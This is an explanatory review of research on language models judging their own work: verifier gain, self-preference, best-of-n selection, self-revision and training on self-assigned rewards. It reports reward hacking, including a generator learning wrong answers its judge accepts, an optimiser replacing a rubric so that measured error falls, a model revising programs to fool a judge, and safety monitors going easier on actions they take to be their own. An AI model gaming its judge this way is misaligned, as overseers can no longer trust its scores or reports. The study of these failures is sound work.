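The case against self-judging starts from the fact that a model can repeat a mistake when it checks its work. Suppose it multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 418 instead of 408. A second attempt will probably expose this slip. But if the model has learned that every fourth year is a leap year, and not the exception for most century years, it will answer that 1900 had 366 days and get 366 again when it checks, because it applies the same rule.

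Suppose two models each answer 60 per cent of questions correctly, and each judges its answers by solving the problem again and comparing. The first makes random errors that can occur on any question. It rejects many correct answers because its second attempt is wrong, but it rarely accepts a wrong one because two random errors seldom match. The second always gives the same wrong answers to the same 40 per cent of questions, so it accepts every answer it gives. Self-judging therefore helps only the first model, even though both are equally accurate as generators.

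Real models make both kinds of mistake. In the invented example below, one judge grades 100 answers by other models and 100 of its own, and 60 in each set are correct.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers | 54 of 60 | 9 of 40 |
| The judge's own answers | 57 of 60 | 28 of 40 |

The judge correctly assesses 85 out of 100 answers by other models, but only 69 out of 100 of its own. Per 100 answers, it accepts three more correct ones when they are its own, but it also accepts 70 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 22.5 per cent for other models' answers. On a test set with one of the judge's own answers for every nine by other models, its accuracy would be 83.4 per cent, which would barely reflect how much worse it is at judging its own work.

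The effect on filtering follows from a short formula. If *a* is the share of correct answers before filtering, TPR the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and FPR its false-positive rate, then among the accepted answers

correct : wrong = *a* × TPR : (1 − *a*) × FPR.

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This factor is 4 when the judge filters other models' answers, which raises accuracy from 60 to 86 per cent, but only about 1.4 when it filters its own, which raises accuracy to 67 per cent. If the judge accepted wrong answers as readily as correct ones, filtering would achieve nothing, however accurate the judge was overall.

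### Judging oneself, a relative or a stranger

Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged their own answers and those of other models, from both the same family and different families, on nine benchmarks with known solutions. The main measure was *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy.

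Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged answers from their own family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges overall, but they also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers (a higher false-positive rate) when those answers came from themselves or their family. Their false-positive rate was slightly lower on answers from other families. Further training in reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy as generators by 35 points, but it also raised their false-positive rate on their own answers.

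These results are evidence against extrapolating from reward models to the conclusion that a larger judge is simply harder to fool. When the same model generates and judges solutions, a more capable judge also has to catch the mistakes of a more capable generator.

Lu and colleagues also used a numerical representation of the text to measure how similar two models' solutions were. When the solutions were more similar, the judge accepted more wrong answers and, across families, verifier gain was lower. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear relation, and a second measure of similarity showed a very slight trend in the opposite direction.

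Besides shared misconceptions, another explanation is that the newer reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of those from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1 or 2 per cent of those from the two older families. Any mistakes left in such an answer have already got past one check by the same model, so there are fewer for a second check to catch.

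The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of which model wrote the answers from the effect of how strong that model is. A strong model that judges other families' work mostly judges weaker models. If the strong model's own answers are right 90 per cent of the time, filtering them can add at most 10 points, while filtering answers from a model that is right 40 per cent of the time could add 60. Some of the advantage of judging other families' work may come from this greater room for improvement.

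Verifier gain can also mislead as a forecast because it pools all questions. If a model always gets an easy question right and a hard one wrong, a judge that accepts every answer to the first and none to the second has a verifier gain of 50 points, but drawing more answers still solves only the easy question. To choose among answers to one question, a judge has to tell those answers apart, and knowing which questions are hard doesn't help. Lu and colleagues tested the measure by letting generators retry up to ten times until the judge accepted, and found that predicted and actual gains were correlated. That supports using verifier gain to rank pairs of models, though its size may still overstate what a loop can achieve.

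A different model is not necessarily a better judge. Before any training in Zhou's experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters accepted 65 per cent of its own wrong answers to school mathematics problems. A Llama model accepted 48 per cent of the same answers and a Gemma model 76 per cent. Llama also rejected more correct answers, so the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for wrong ones (TPR/FPR) was about 1.5 for Qwen, 1.6 for Llama and 1.3 for Gemma. On this test, authorship mattered less than each judge's general leniency. Llama was even stricter with its own work, accepting only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers in a smaller test. The answer format in Zhou's experiment suppressed reasoning and held Qwen's accuracy to 21 per cent, so the exact rates won't carry over to normal use.

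### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to spot

To separate the effect of a generator's strength from that of its identity, every judge has to mark every generator's solutions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Variation in Verification*, using fifteen models as both generators and judges on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. To compare how well judges caught mistakes, they used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so that stronger generators' mistakes didn't come from a harder set of problems.

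In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17 per cent of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have the same developer, which could explain part of the drop. But in all three subjects, nearly all fifteen judges tended to reject a smaller share of wrong answers when stronger models wrote them.

The reason seems to be that weak and strong models make different kinds of errors. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes. A strong model may overlook a case near the start and then reason correctly from the faulty premise, so every later step looks sound. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to label the errors, and it found fewer obvious mistakes as the generators became stronger.

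Problem difficulty mostly affected the opposite error, the rejection of correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic graders, reports that judges in that study rejected 49 per cent of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent in the easiest. Judges often worked out their own solution for comparison. On hard problems this solution was often wrong, so they rejected correct answers that disagreed with it.

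As a model becomes more capable, it gets better at judging, but its own solutions also become harder to judge. When Song and colleagues varied the judge and the generator separately, a more capable judge widened the generation-verification gap and a more capable generator narrowed it. When one model does both jobs, which effect is larger depends on the task and the model.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) is the most direct test of whether it matters that the judge wrote the program. Two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, wrote short programs, and each then judged those of its own programs that had passed a benchmark's few original tests. Some of these failed a much larger set of tests. Zhang measured whether the judge rated the faulty programs lower by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen sound program outscores a randomly chosen faulty one. A judge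 that guesses would get 0.5.

The two models scored 0.62 and 0.64 on their own programs, compared with 0.89 and 0.79 on the faulty programs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They did about as poorly on each other's programs, with all four pairings of judge and author between 0.59 and 0.64, so the lower scores need not mean that a model is blind to its own mistakes. In the main comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.025 lower on its own programs than the other judge did on the same ones, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.090 lower to 0.040 higher. Zhang calls the question unresolved, since a modest penalty for judging one's own work would fit the data as well as no penalty.

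The low scores are themselves uncertain. In Zhang's audit of a small model's training, only about 48 per cent of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set were actually wrong. If the larger models' programs were similarly mixed, their judges were marked down partly for missing faults that didn't exist. Most of the faulty programs also had no sound program for the same task to compare them with, so even these modest scores may reflect a sense of which tasks are error-prone rather than which programs are wrong.

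This evidence narrows the scope of the shared-misconception argument. Many mistakes by strong models are hard for any comparable judge to catch, whether or not it is related to the model that made them. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges together provide only about as much independent information as two independent votes, so models from different developers can share misconceptions.

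### Favouritism and justified preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own text over text by others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave an early account of it in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They distinguish it from *self-recognition*, the ability to tell one's own output from other writing, and note that a model could have either without the other. "Self" here means only that the same network wrote and judged the text.

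A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates favouritism from good judgment by counting self-preference as harmful only when the judge's own answer was objectively worse. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. Harmful self-preference remained, mainly on questions the judge had answered badly, and was more pronounced in stronger models. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

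A model that makes fewer mistakes can still be more biased towards the mistakes it does make. Suppose a strong model gets 5 questions in 100 wrong and prefers its own wrong answer in 80 per cent of those cases, while a weak model gets 30 wrong and prefers its own answer in half of them. The strong model then makes 4 bad choices and the weak one 15. This makes the strong model the better judge of finished answers, but the worse judge in a self-judging loop, where the only questions left to improve are the ones the model gets wrong.

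Other experiments, several of them summarised by Zhang, change the clues to authorship, with mixed results. When Mahbub and Feng (2025) altered texts to disguise who had written them, self-preference fell, but it returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences, which suggests that style isn't its only source. Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that models monitoring actions for safety were more lenient when the layout of the conversation implied that an action was their own, but not when they were simply told so. Guey and Bougault (2026) found no detectable self-preference when models judged revisions of their own drafts. However, a separate check had already validated those revisions, so the result is better evidence of how models choose among sound texts than of how willing they are to accept their own mistakes.

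Zhang also told the two programming judges that they had written the code, which was sometimes true and sometimes false. DeepSeek-V4-Pro became relatively harsher towards faulty programs when the claim was true, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro showed no detectable change. Neither result suggests that the judges favoured their own work, so open favouritism seems avoidable in at least some settings. But removing it would not correct a misconception, because a judge that has the leap-year rule wrong would accept an incorrect answer of 366 days from any author.

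### What a self-assigned grade is worth

A developer who can afford only a few human labels can estimate a model's accuracy by having a judge grade thousands of answers cheaply. The labels are then used to correct the judge's average error, a step called *debiasing*. Zhang reports that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on this approach in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can cut the number of labels required by more than half.

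Such a limit comes from the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the simple case where verdicts are free and unlimited, the best correction reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ². Suppose a model answers 90 questions in 100 correctly, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of the 100 answers. If the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones, ρ² is 0.44, and the number of labels needed falls from 1,000 to about 560. If it accepts every answer, it is still right on 90, but its verdicts carry no information and so save no labels.

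In both rows of the invented table, the judge is more accurate than the model it grades, so the limit of one half doesn't apply. By the same formula, the judge would save 47 per cent of the labels when grading other models' answers, but only 12 per cent when grading its own.

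## What happens when a model only selects or revises its own answers?

A judge's mistakes can do damage even without any training, because the answers it selects for the user contain more of whatever it overrates.

### The reported gain and the real one

Suppose that judge scores and true quality both follow a normal distribution, each measured in standard deviations from its own average, and that the correlation between them is ρ. The quality of an answer then splits into two parts:

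quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise.

The noise has mean zero and is independent of the score. Best-of-*n* compares only scores, so it doesn't favour good or bad noise, and the winner's expected quality is ρ times its expected score. That expected score is the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proves this result, which is the simplest form of the regressional effect.

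| Draws (n) | Gain in judge's score | True gain if ρ = 0.5 | True gain if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |

With 16 draws, selection raises the judge's score by 1.77 standard deviations. True quality rises by half as much if its correlation with the judge's score is 0.5, and by a fifth as much if the correlation is 0.2. The gap between the gain in score and the gain in quality grows with *n*, so the score increasingly overstates the improvement, even though quality is still rising.

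A weak judge also needs more draws. To match what a perfect judge gets from 4 draws, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 needs about 31, and one with a correlation of 0.2 needs more than 4 million. Reddy and Karmakar also give a simpler rule: matching *N* draws with a perfect judge takes *N* to the power 1/ρ² draws with an imperfect one, where ρ is the correlation. That rule holds only for very large numbers of draws. For the judge with a correlation of 0.5, it would give 256 draws instead of 31.

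### When more draws make the answer worse

In this model, true quality never falls as long as ρ is above zero. But a correlation describes ordinary answers as a whole, while selection depends on the few that score highest. Wahi shows how much this matters with a numerical example in which two judges score a generator's five possible outputs. One judge overrates rare outputs, and the other overrates the most common one.

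| Output | Probability | True quality | Rare-error judge | Common-error judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The rare-error judge's scores have a correlation of 0.93 with true quality, because the outputs it misjudges rarely occur. Average quality rises from 0.31 for a single draw to 0.68 when this judge picks the best of eight. It then falls to 0.29 with 100 draws and 0.10 with 1,000, by which point the judge almost always has a copy of output e to choose. A developer who measured the correlation on a few hundred ordinary outputs would have had no warning of this fall.

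The common-error judge has a correlation of −0.43, and using it lowers average quality to 0.18 with two draws and almost to zero with eight.

Reddy and Karmakar looked for the same reversal in searches over very short computer programs, using small learned judges and running the programs to check the results. In a setting with six possible instructions, true quality peaked near 512 draws and then fell. In a richer setting with about 10 billion possible programs, quality levelled off with a judge whose scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with true quality, and was still improving at 4,096 draws with a stronger judge. The weaker judge's picks achieved only about a third of the quality of a perfect judge's picks, although the correlation suggested they would achieve half.

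### Sixteen programs for each problem

Zhou tested selection by a language model that judged its own answers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, and then judged all 1,920 without running them. Zhou ran every program against unit tests, which check a program's output automatically. The judge never saw these tests.

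With one program per problem, the judge-truth gap, which is the judge's acceptance rate minus the share of programs that passed the tests, was 0.20. When the judge chose among 16 programs per problem, the gap for its selections was 0.588 (95 per cent interval 0.506 to 0.669). The pass rate rose from 27 to 29 per cent, while the implied acceptance rate rose from about 47 to 88 per cent. Over 120 problems, that is roughly 49 more accepted selections and two or three more working programs. Two further batches of programs gave similar gaps.

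In a separate check on the same problems, the judge assessed single programs and accepted 88 per cent of the working ones and 45 per cent of the faulty ones. If those rates held within each problem, choosing an accepted program would have raised the pass rate from 30 to about 46 per cent. It didn't, most likely because the judge's verdicts partly reflect how easy a problem is, which doesn't help it choose among 16 attempts at the same problem.

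Some problems may also have had no working program among the 16, so no judge could have raised the pass rate on them. A sound judge would have rejected all 16, but this one usually accepted at least one, because each extra attempt was another chance for a faulty program to look right.

The size of the gap also depends on the wording of the judging prompt. Zhou had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters judge the same 1,920 programs with two prompts. Strict instructions produced a gap of −0.106 after selection, meaning that the judge rejected too many programs, while more lenient instructions produced a gap of 0.722.

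Zhou found a similar gap in competition mathematics. Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school contest, and judged them under strict instructions. The gap for its selections was 0.348. This evidence is weaker, because 21 per cent of the solutions were cut off before they finished and 32 per cent contained no readable final answer. When Zhou counted all of these solutions as rejected, the gap for a single solution was still 0.090. That calculation is evidence of a gap before selection, but not of how much selection widened it.

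The harm seems smaller with stronger models. Reddy and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write at least 32 programs for each problem in MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python tasks, and score them without running them. They divided the average test result of the judge's pick by that of the best program available. As the number of programs rose from 2 to 32, this ratio fell from 0.835 to 0.729 on MBPP and from 0.889 to 0.750 on HumanEval. The ratio could fall without the picks getting worse, because the best of 32 programs is usually better than the best of 2.

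The comparison also covers a narrow set of problems. On half of the MBPP problems and 89 per cent of the HumanEval ones, Haiku's programs all did equally well or equally badly. Reddy and Karmakar excluded these problems because no program was better than the others, which left only 18 from HumanEval. Haiku wrote all of its programs as honest attempts, but on 13 per cent of the remaining problems, the judge gave a score of 0.8 or more to at least one program that scored 0.2 or less on the tests.

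### Five rounds of rewriting

Pan and colleagues gave the early demonstration of this failure in revision with an essay experiment. They took 23 college application essays written by people and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each rewrite them for five rounds under four conditions, which produced 92 sequences of drafts per model. They hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the drafts on the same rubric as the judge. Three people graded each draft, and nobody saw two drafts from the same sequence.

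With GPT-3.5, the human graders and the judge gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human graders saw no improvement after the first round, or saw the essays get worse.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each draft on its own, without the earlier drafts and comments. These grades stayed close to the human ones, which counts against their suggestion that the author and judge fail together because they are the same model. The separate grader was also the same model, with any blind spots that model has, and it did not inflate its scores, so something in the conversation must have contributed to the inflation.

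To find the cause, the researchers varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could each see. When both saw one earlier round, or both saw three, the judge's scores rose above the human scores, and the difference was larger with three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A longer history therefore can't be the whole explanation, since these mismatched pairs saw more text than the pair that had one round each. Sharing the same history mattered more. With only 23 essays in each condition, though, a modest difference could have gone undetected.

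Starting a new conversation each time the judge grades a draft is an obvious remedy and takes almost no extra work, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work in a loop, because the separate grader's scores didn't influence the revisions. Once an author revises in response to those scores, it may start producing essays that this grader overrates.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less. Its scores still exceeded the human scores for the middle drafts, but the human scores rose in later rounds instead of falling. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less vulnerable, but two models are too few to establish this.

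Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment, with human graders, on models from 2025 or 2026. Many studies of self-revision report higher scores, but often only a model did the scoring. In *Self-Critique-Guided Curiosity Refinement* (2025), ten models criticised and revised their answers, and the combined score for honesty and helpfulness rose for all ten. GPT-4o scored all the answers, including its own, whose average rose from 7.13 to 8.63. The essay experiment would also have looked like a success if judged only by GPT-3.5's scores, so these figures can't show whether the answers improved or the judge's scores were inflated.

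In the nearest check on newer models, Reddy and Karmakar had a model revise programs four times to try to fool a judge, and showed it the judge's score after each attempt. The revisions made the programs worse, lowering the share of tests passed from 0.878 to 0.733, and the judge's average score also fell, from 0.679 to 0.567. This is some evidence that repeated feedback does not always inflate a judge's scores. It is weaker evidence about ordinary self-refinement, where the model is trying to improve its work, or about essays, where the judge has no fixed requirements to check.

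### Rewriting the instructions

Selection and revision affect one answer at a time, whereas *prompt optimisation* changes the instructions the model receives with every question. An optimiser, usually a language model, proposes an edit to the prompt. The system tries the new prompt on a set of cases and keeps the edit if the score improves. The model's weights stay fixed, but the edit affects every later answer until someone removes it.

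Wahi compares prompt optimisation with selection and training. Best-of-n can return only answers that the generator already produces, and the number of draws limits its KL distance from the generator. Restricting a prompt's length or the number of edits doesn't usefully limit how far behaviour can move, because a single line may alter every answer. In that respect prompt optimisation is more like training. But people can read a prompt, compare it with earlier versions and restore one of them, none of which is practical with billions of weights.

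People can read a prompt and still fail to predict its effects. In one case Wahi describes, an edit led a model to explain its decisions in the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge went from accepting 23.1 per cent of the explanations to accepting 80.0 per cent, while the model's precision at identifying defects did not change. Someone reading the prompt could easily mistake an instruction about vocabulary for a harmless improvement in style.

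*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that reviewed contracts and software, with agents and judges from a single model family. In an early version, a judge rated software projects from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring those ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the surrounding program filled in a 3 for each missing rating. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's many 4s and 5s had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system adopted the edit.

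The fault there was in the program around the judge, not in the judge's opinion of the software, but the search kept any change that improved the score, whatever the reason. In another incident, a corrupted reference label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules from a prompt, which can affect every contract the system reviews afterwards. Notes that an agent saves for later tasks can spread an error in the same way.

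Wahi also points out a weakness similar to the shared history in the essay experiment. When a reviewing model rejected an edit, the optimiser could revise it up to three times, with the earlier objections still in its conversation. The objections helped the optimiser fix real faults, but it could also learn from them what the reviewer would accept.

These incidents come from one company's work, on test sets of 9 to 100 cases with mostly single runs. They show that such failures happen, but not how often, or whether prompt optimisation is riskier than the alternatives. Wahi argues that no general ranking exists, and the five-output example supports this. The example represents a prompt, very loosely, as a limited push towards one end of the range of outputs. With the rare-error judge, the push was too weak to concentrate on the worst output, and average quality ended at 0.60. The same limit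 gave no protection with the common-error judge, and average quality fell to 0.04.

Developers often combine the methods, which compounds the risks. Suppose one answer in 200 contains a flaw that raises the judge's score. Sixteen draws will include at least one such answer about 8 per cent of the time. If an optimised prompt makes the flaw appear in one answer in ten, that figure rises to about 81 per cent. A previously safe number of draws may therefore be far too many once the prompt has been optimised.

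### Penalising unusual answers

A correction can make a judge's scores more accurate on average without changing which answer best-of-n selects. Reddy and Karmakar used test results to fit a curve that converted judge scores into more accurate ones. The average error on new problems fell by 30 per cent, but programs with higher original scores still had higher corrected scores, so the ranking stayed the same. To improve selection, a correction has to lower some programs' scores relative to others by enough to change the ranking.

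*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes lowering the scores of answers that look unlike the generator's usual output, on the theory that a judge is least reliable on them. Lowering a score because of uncertainty about the answer is called *pessimism*. The judge here is a separate reward model, whose layers turn each answer into lists of numbers that represent its features. The method trains a second, smaller network to predict one of these lists, using ordinary answers from the generator as examples, with no labels saying which are correct.

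The small network predicts well for answers like those it trained on and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its prediction error measures how unusual an answer is. The system then picks the answer with the highest value of

judge's score − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The experiments drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The small network was trained only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard covers many other kinds of reasoning. Each table entry gives the highest accuracy at any number of draws, then the accuracy at 512 draws, both in per cent.

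| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Judge's score minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. Using the judge's own features to represent the answer was important. When the small network learned to predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy at 512 draws never exceeded 74.9 per cent. Larger versions of the small network predicted the features about twice as accurately but led to slightly worse selections, apparently because they also predicted unusual answers well.

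On the two harder sets, shown in the other two columns, the system did best when it ignored the judge's score and chose the most typical answer. Adding the score back lowered performance by 11 points on BIG-Bench Hard at 512 draws. So the penalty limited the damage from a bad judge but couldn't make its scores useful. The best value of λ also depends on how reliable the judge is, which developers can't measure without correct answers.

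Part of the penalty's benefit may come from lowering the rank of badly formatted answers. In one example, the judge ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format for the final number, which most of the generator's answers followed, so a simple format check might have rejected it too.

The bigger problem for a model that judges its own work is that the penalty relies on the judge's worst errors being on unusual answers. In the five-output example, the penalty would help with the rare-error judge by lowering the scores of outputs d and e. It would make matters worse with the common-error judge, because output a is worthless and also the generator's most typical answer. A model that has the same misconception as author and as judge makes the common-error judge's kind of mistake. *From Curiosity to Caution*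 tested one small generator with separate reward models, so it doesn't show how much of a self-judge's error the penalty could remove.

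## Does training on its own verdicts make a model more correct or more convincing?

Selection can only return answers the generator already produces. Training on the judge's verdicts changes which answers the generator produces, so the model may become correct more often, or better at writing answers its judge accepts. Early results looked encouraging.

### Two rounds on Llama 2

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 70B in three iterations. In the first, the model learned from 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of grading whose scores agreed with human rankings. It began judging its own answers in the second iteration, when it wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. Preference optimisation then trained it to favour the answer with the highest average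 grade over the one with the lowest. The third iteration repeated the process with the newly trained model.

GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 256 test prompts. The second model beat the first in 55.5 per cent of comparisons and lost in 11.7 per cent. The third beat the second in 47.7 per cent and lost in 12.5 per cent. The researchers also compared answers to 50 of the prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and also favoured the later models.

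These comparisons measure how good the answers seem, which is not quite the same as correctness. The average answer more than doubled in length between the first model and the third, and longer answers tend to get better grades. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model to use knowledge it already had. They also used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare saved versions of their own model and decide when to stop training.

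Two rounds of self-judging are too few to show whether the improvement lasts. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran three rounds of a similar method on smaller models and measured win rates corrected for length. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 20.3, 21.8 and then 16.9 per cent, and the score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell slightly in each round after the first. Every round used the same prompts, which may have contributed to the decline.

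### A judging prompt that held up

Mathematical puzzles allow a clearer test, because a program can check every answer. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, (7 × 3) − 2 is a solution. A frozen copy of the same model judged each answer as correct or incorrect. It received only the puzzle and the proposed solution, so the generator couldn't influence the verdict with a persuasive explanation.

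Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers with all four. With three of the prompts, the generator later found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the judge's reward diverged from the true reward. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the judge remained reliable throughout training. Training with that prompt improved performance by about 20 per cent, roughly as much as training with a program as the judge.

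This is good evidence that a model can learn from its own verdicts when checking is much easier than solving. But the researchers had developed the fourth prompt by repeatedly revising it to reduce false positives, and they used a formal checker to measure the judge's errors. Since all four prompts looked sound early on, a developer without a checker would have struggled to tell which to trust.

In a further experiment, Qwen wrote, solved and judged its own practice problems in integral calculus. It then scored 43 per cent on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Simonds and colleagues report this as an 8 per cent improvement on the base model, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Progress eventually stopped, and the researchers suspect that the frozen judge was limiting further improvement.

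On a simpler set of integrals, the judge wrongly accepted about 10 per cent of wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 10 per cent of correct ones, yet the model kept improving. Such a judge can still teach, because being right is worth, on average, its acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones:

TPR − FPR,

or 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 here, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

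Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies of automatic checkers that random checker errors mainly slow learning, whereas errors that the generator can learn to trigger may halt progress or cause a collapse. In one experiment they describe, by Egashira and colleagues (2026), the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a sound checker.

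### Sharpening what the model already knows

A model can learn from its own verdicts even though they contain no outside information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) offers an explanation called *sharpening*. A model may rate a good answer highly but seldom write it. Best-of-n finds such an answer by drawing many samples, and training can make it the model's usual response. In the simplest version, the model's verdict on an answer is the probability it gives that answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses this version, with the logarithm of the probability as the reward.

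If *p* is an answer's old probability, its new probability under a KL penalty of strength λ is proportional to *p* × exp((log *p*)/λ), which equals

*p*^(1 + 1/λ).

With λ = 1, each round of training squares all the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of question. On the first kind, the model gives the correct answer 40 per cent of the time and each of thirty wrong answers 2 per cent of the time. On the second, it gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time, one wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, and each of ten other wrong answers 2 per cent of the time. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent as training proceeds.

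| Rounds of training | Correct answer is the favourite | Wrong answer is the favourite | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| 1 | 93 | 26 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | 56 |
| 3 | 100 | 2 | 51 |

One round raises accuracy from 35 to 60 per cent, although the model has learned no new facts. Further rounds lower accuracy towards 50 per cent, the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. The model improves quickly on those questions, but on the others it gradually stops giving the correct answers that it used to give some of the time.

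Sharpening is consistent with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model improved at presenting what it knew but not at mathematics. It also predicts that self-training will work only where the model's own score correlates with correctness. A model's verdict on a finished answer is a different score from the probability it assigns to that answer, and may correlate with something other than correctness.

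### A hidden answer key

Zhou tested this by training a model on its own verdicts, without using the correct answers in training. The main experiment used Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters on GSM8K. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, then scored them from 0 to 1. Answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as accepted, and preference optimisation used pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same question.

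Zhou audited the result by comparing answers to 1,319 separate test questions with an answer key that never appeared in a prompt or affected the training. Over two iterations, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In three longer runs of five iterations each, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy on a sample of 128 questions showed no statistically significant change.

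To rule out a more lenient judge as the cause, Zhou also had the frozen starting judge mark the new answers. On the 128-question sample, the share of wrong answers that it accepted rose from 65 to 89 per cent. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44 to 93 per cent, and for the 14-billion-parameter model from 60 to 89. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the wrong answers had become more acceptable to the judge. Those it accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. Judges from other model families also accepted many of them.

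To test whether preference optimisation would cause the inflation whatever the source of the labels, Zhou repeated the training with the same data and method but used the answer key, not the judge's verdicts, to choose between answers. The judge's acceptance rate did not change significantly, and accuracy rose by 0.03. With the judge's verdicts, acceptance rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat, so the verdicts caused the inflation.

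Even with perfect labels, the control gained only three percentage points, so this short training run had little room to improve accuracy. The results are strong evidence that the model's answers became more convincing, but the flat accuracy is weaker evidence that the model's own verdicts kept it from becoming much more correct.

### Where the gap comes from

The arithmetic behind these figures is short. If *a* is again the share of correct answers, the judge accepts a fraction 1 − FNR of these and a fraction FPR of the rest, which makes an overall acceptance rate of

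*a*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *a*)FPR.

Subtracting *a* gives the familiar formula for the judge-truth gap:

gap = (1 − *a*)FPR − *a* × FNR.

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, and the judge accepted 0.964 of the correct answers and 0.651 of the wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate should therefore be 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which matches the measured rate. Acceptance exceeded accuracy by 0.507 before training. Training raised this gap to 0.735, so about two-thirds of the final gap was already present because the judge was far too lenient.

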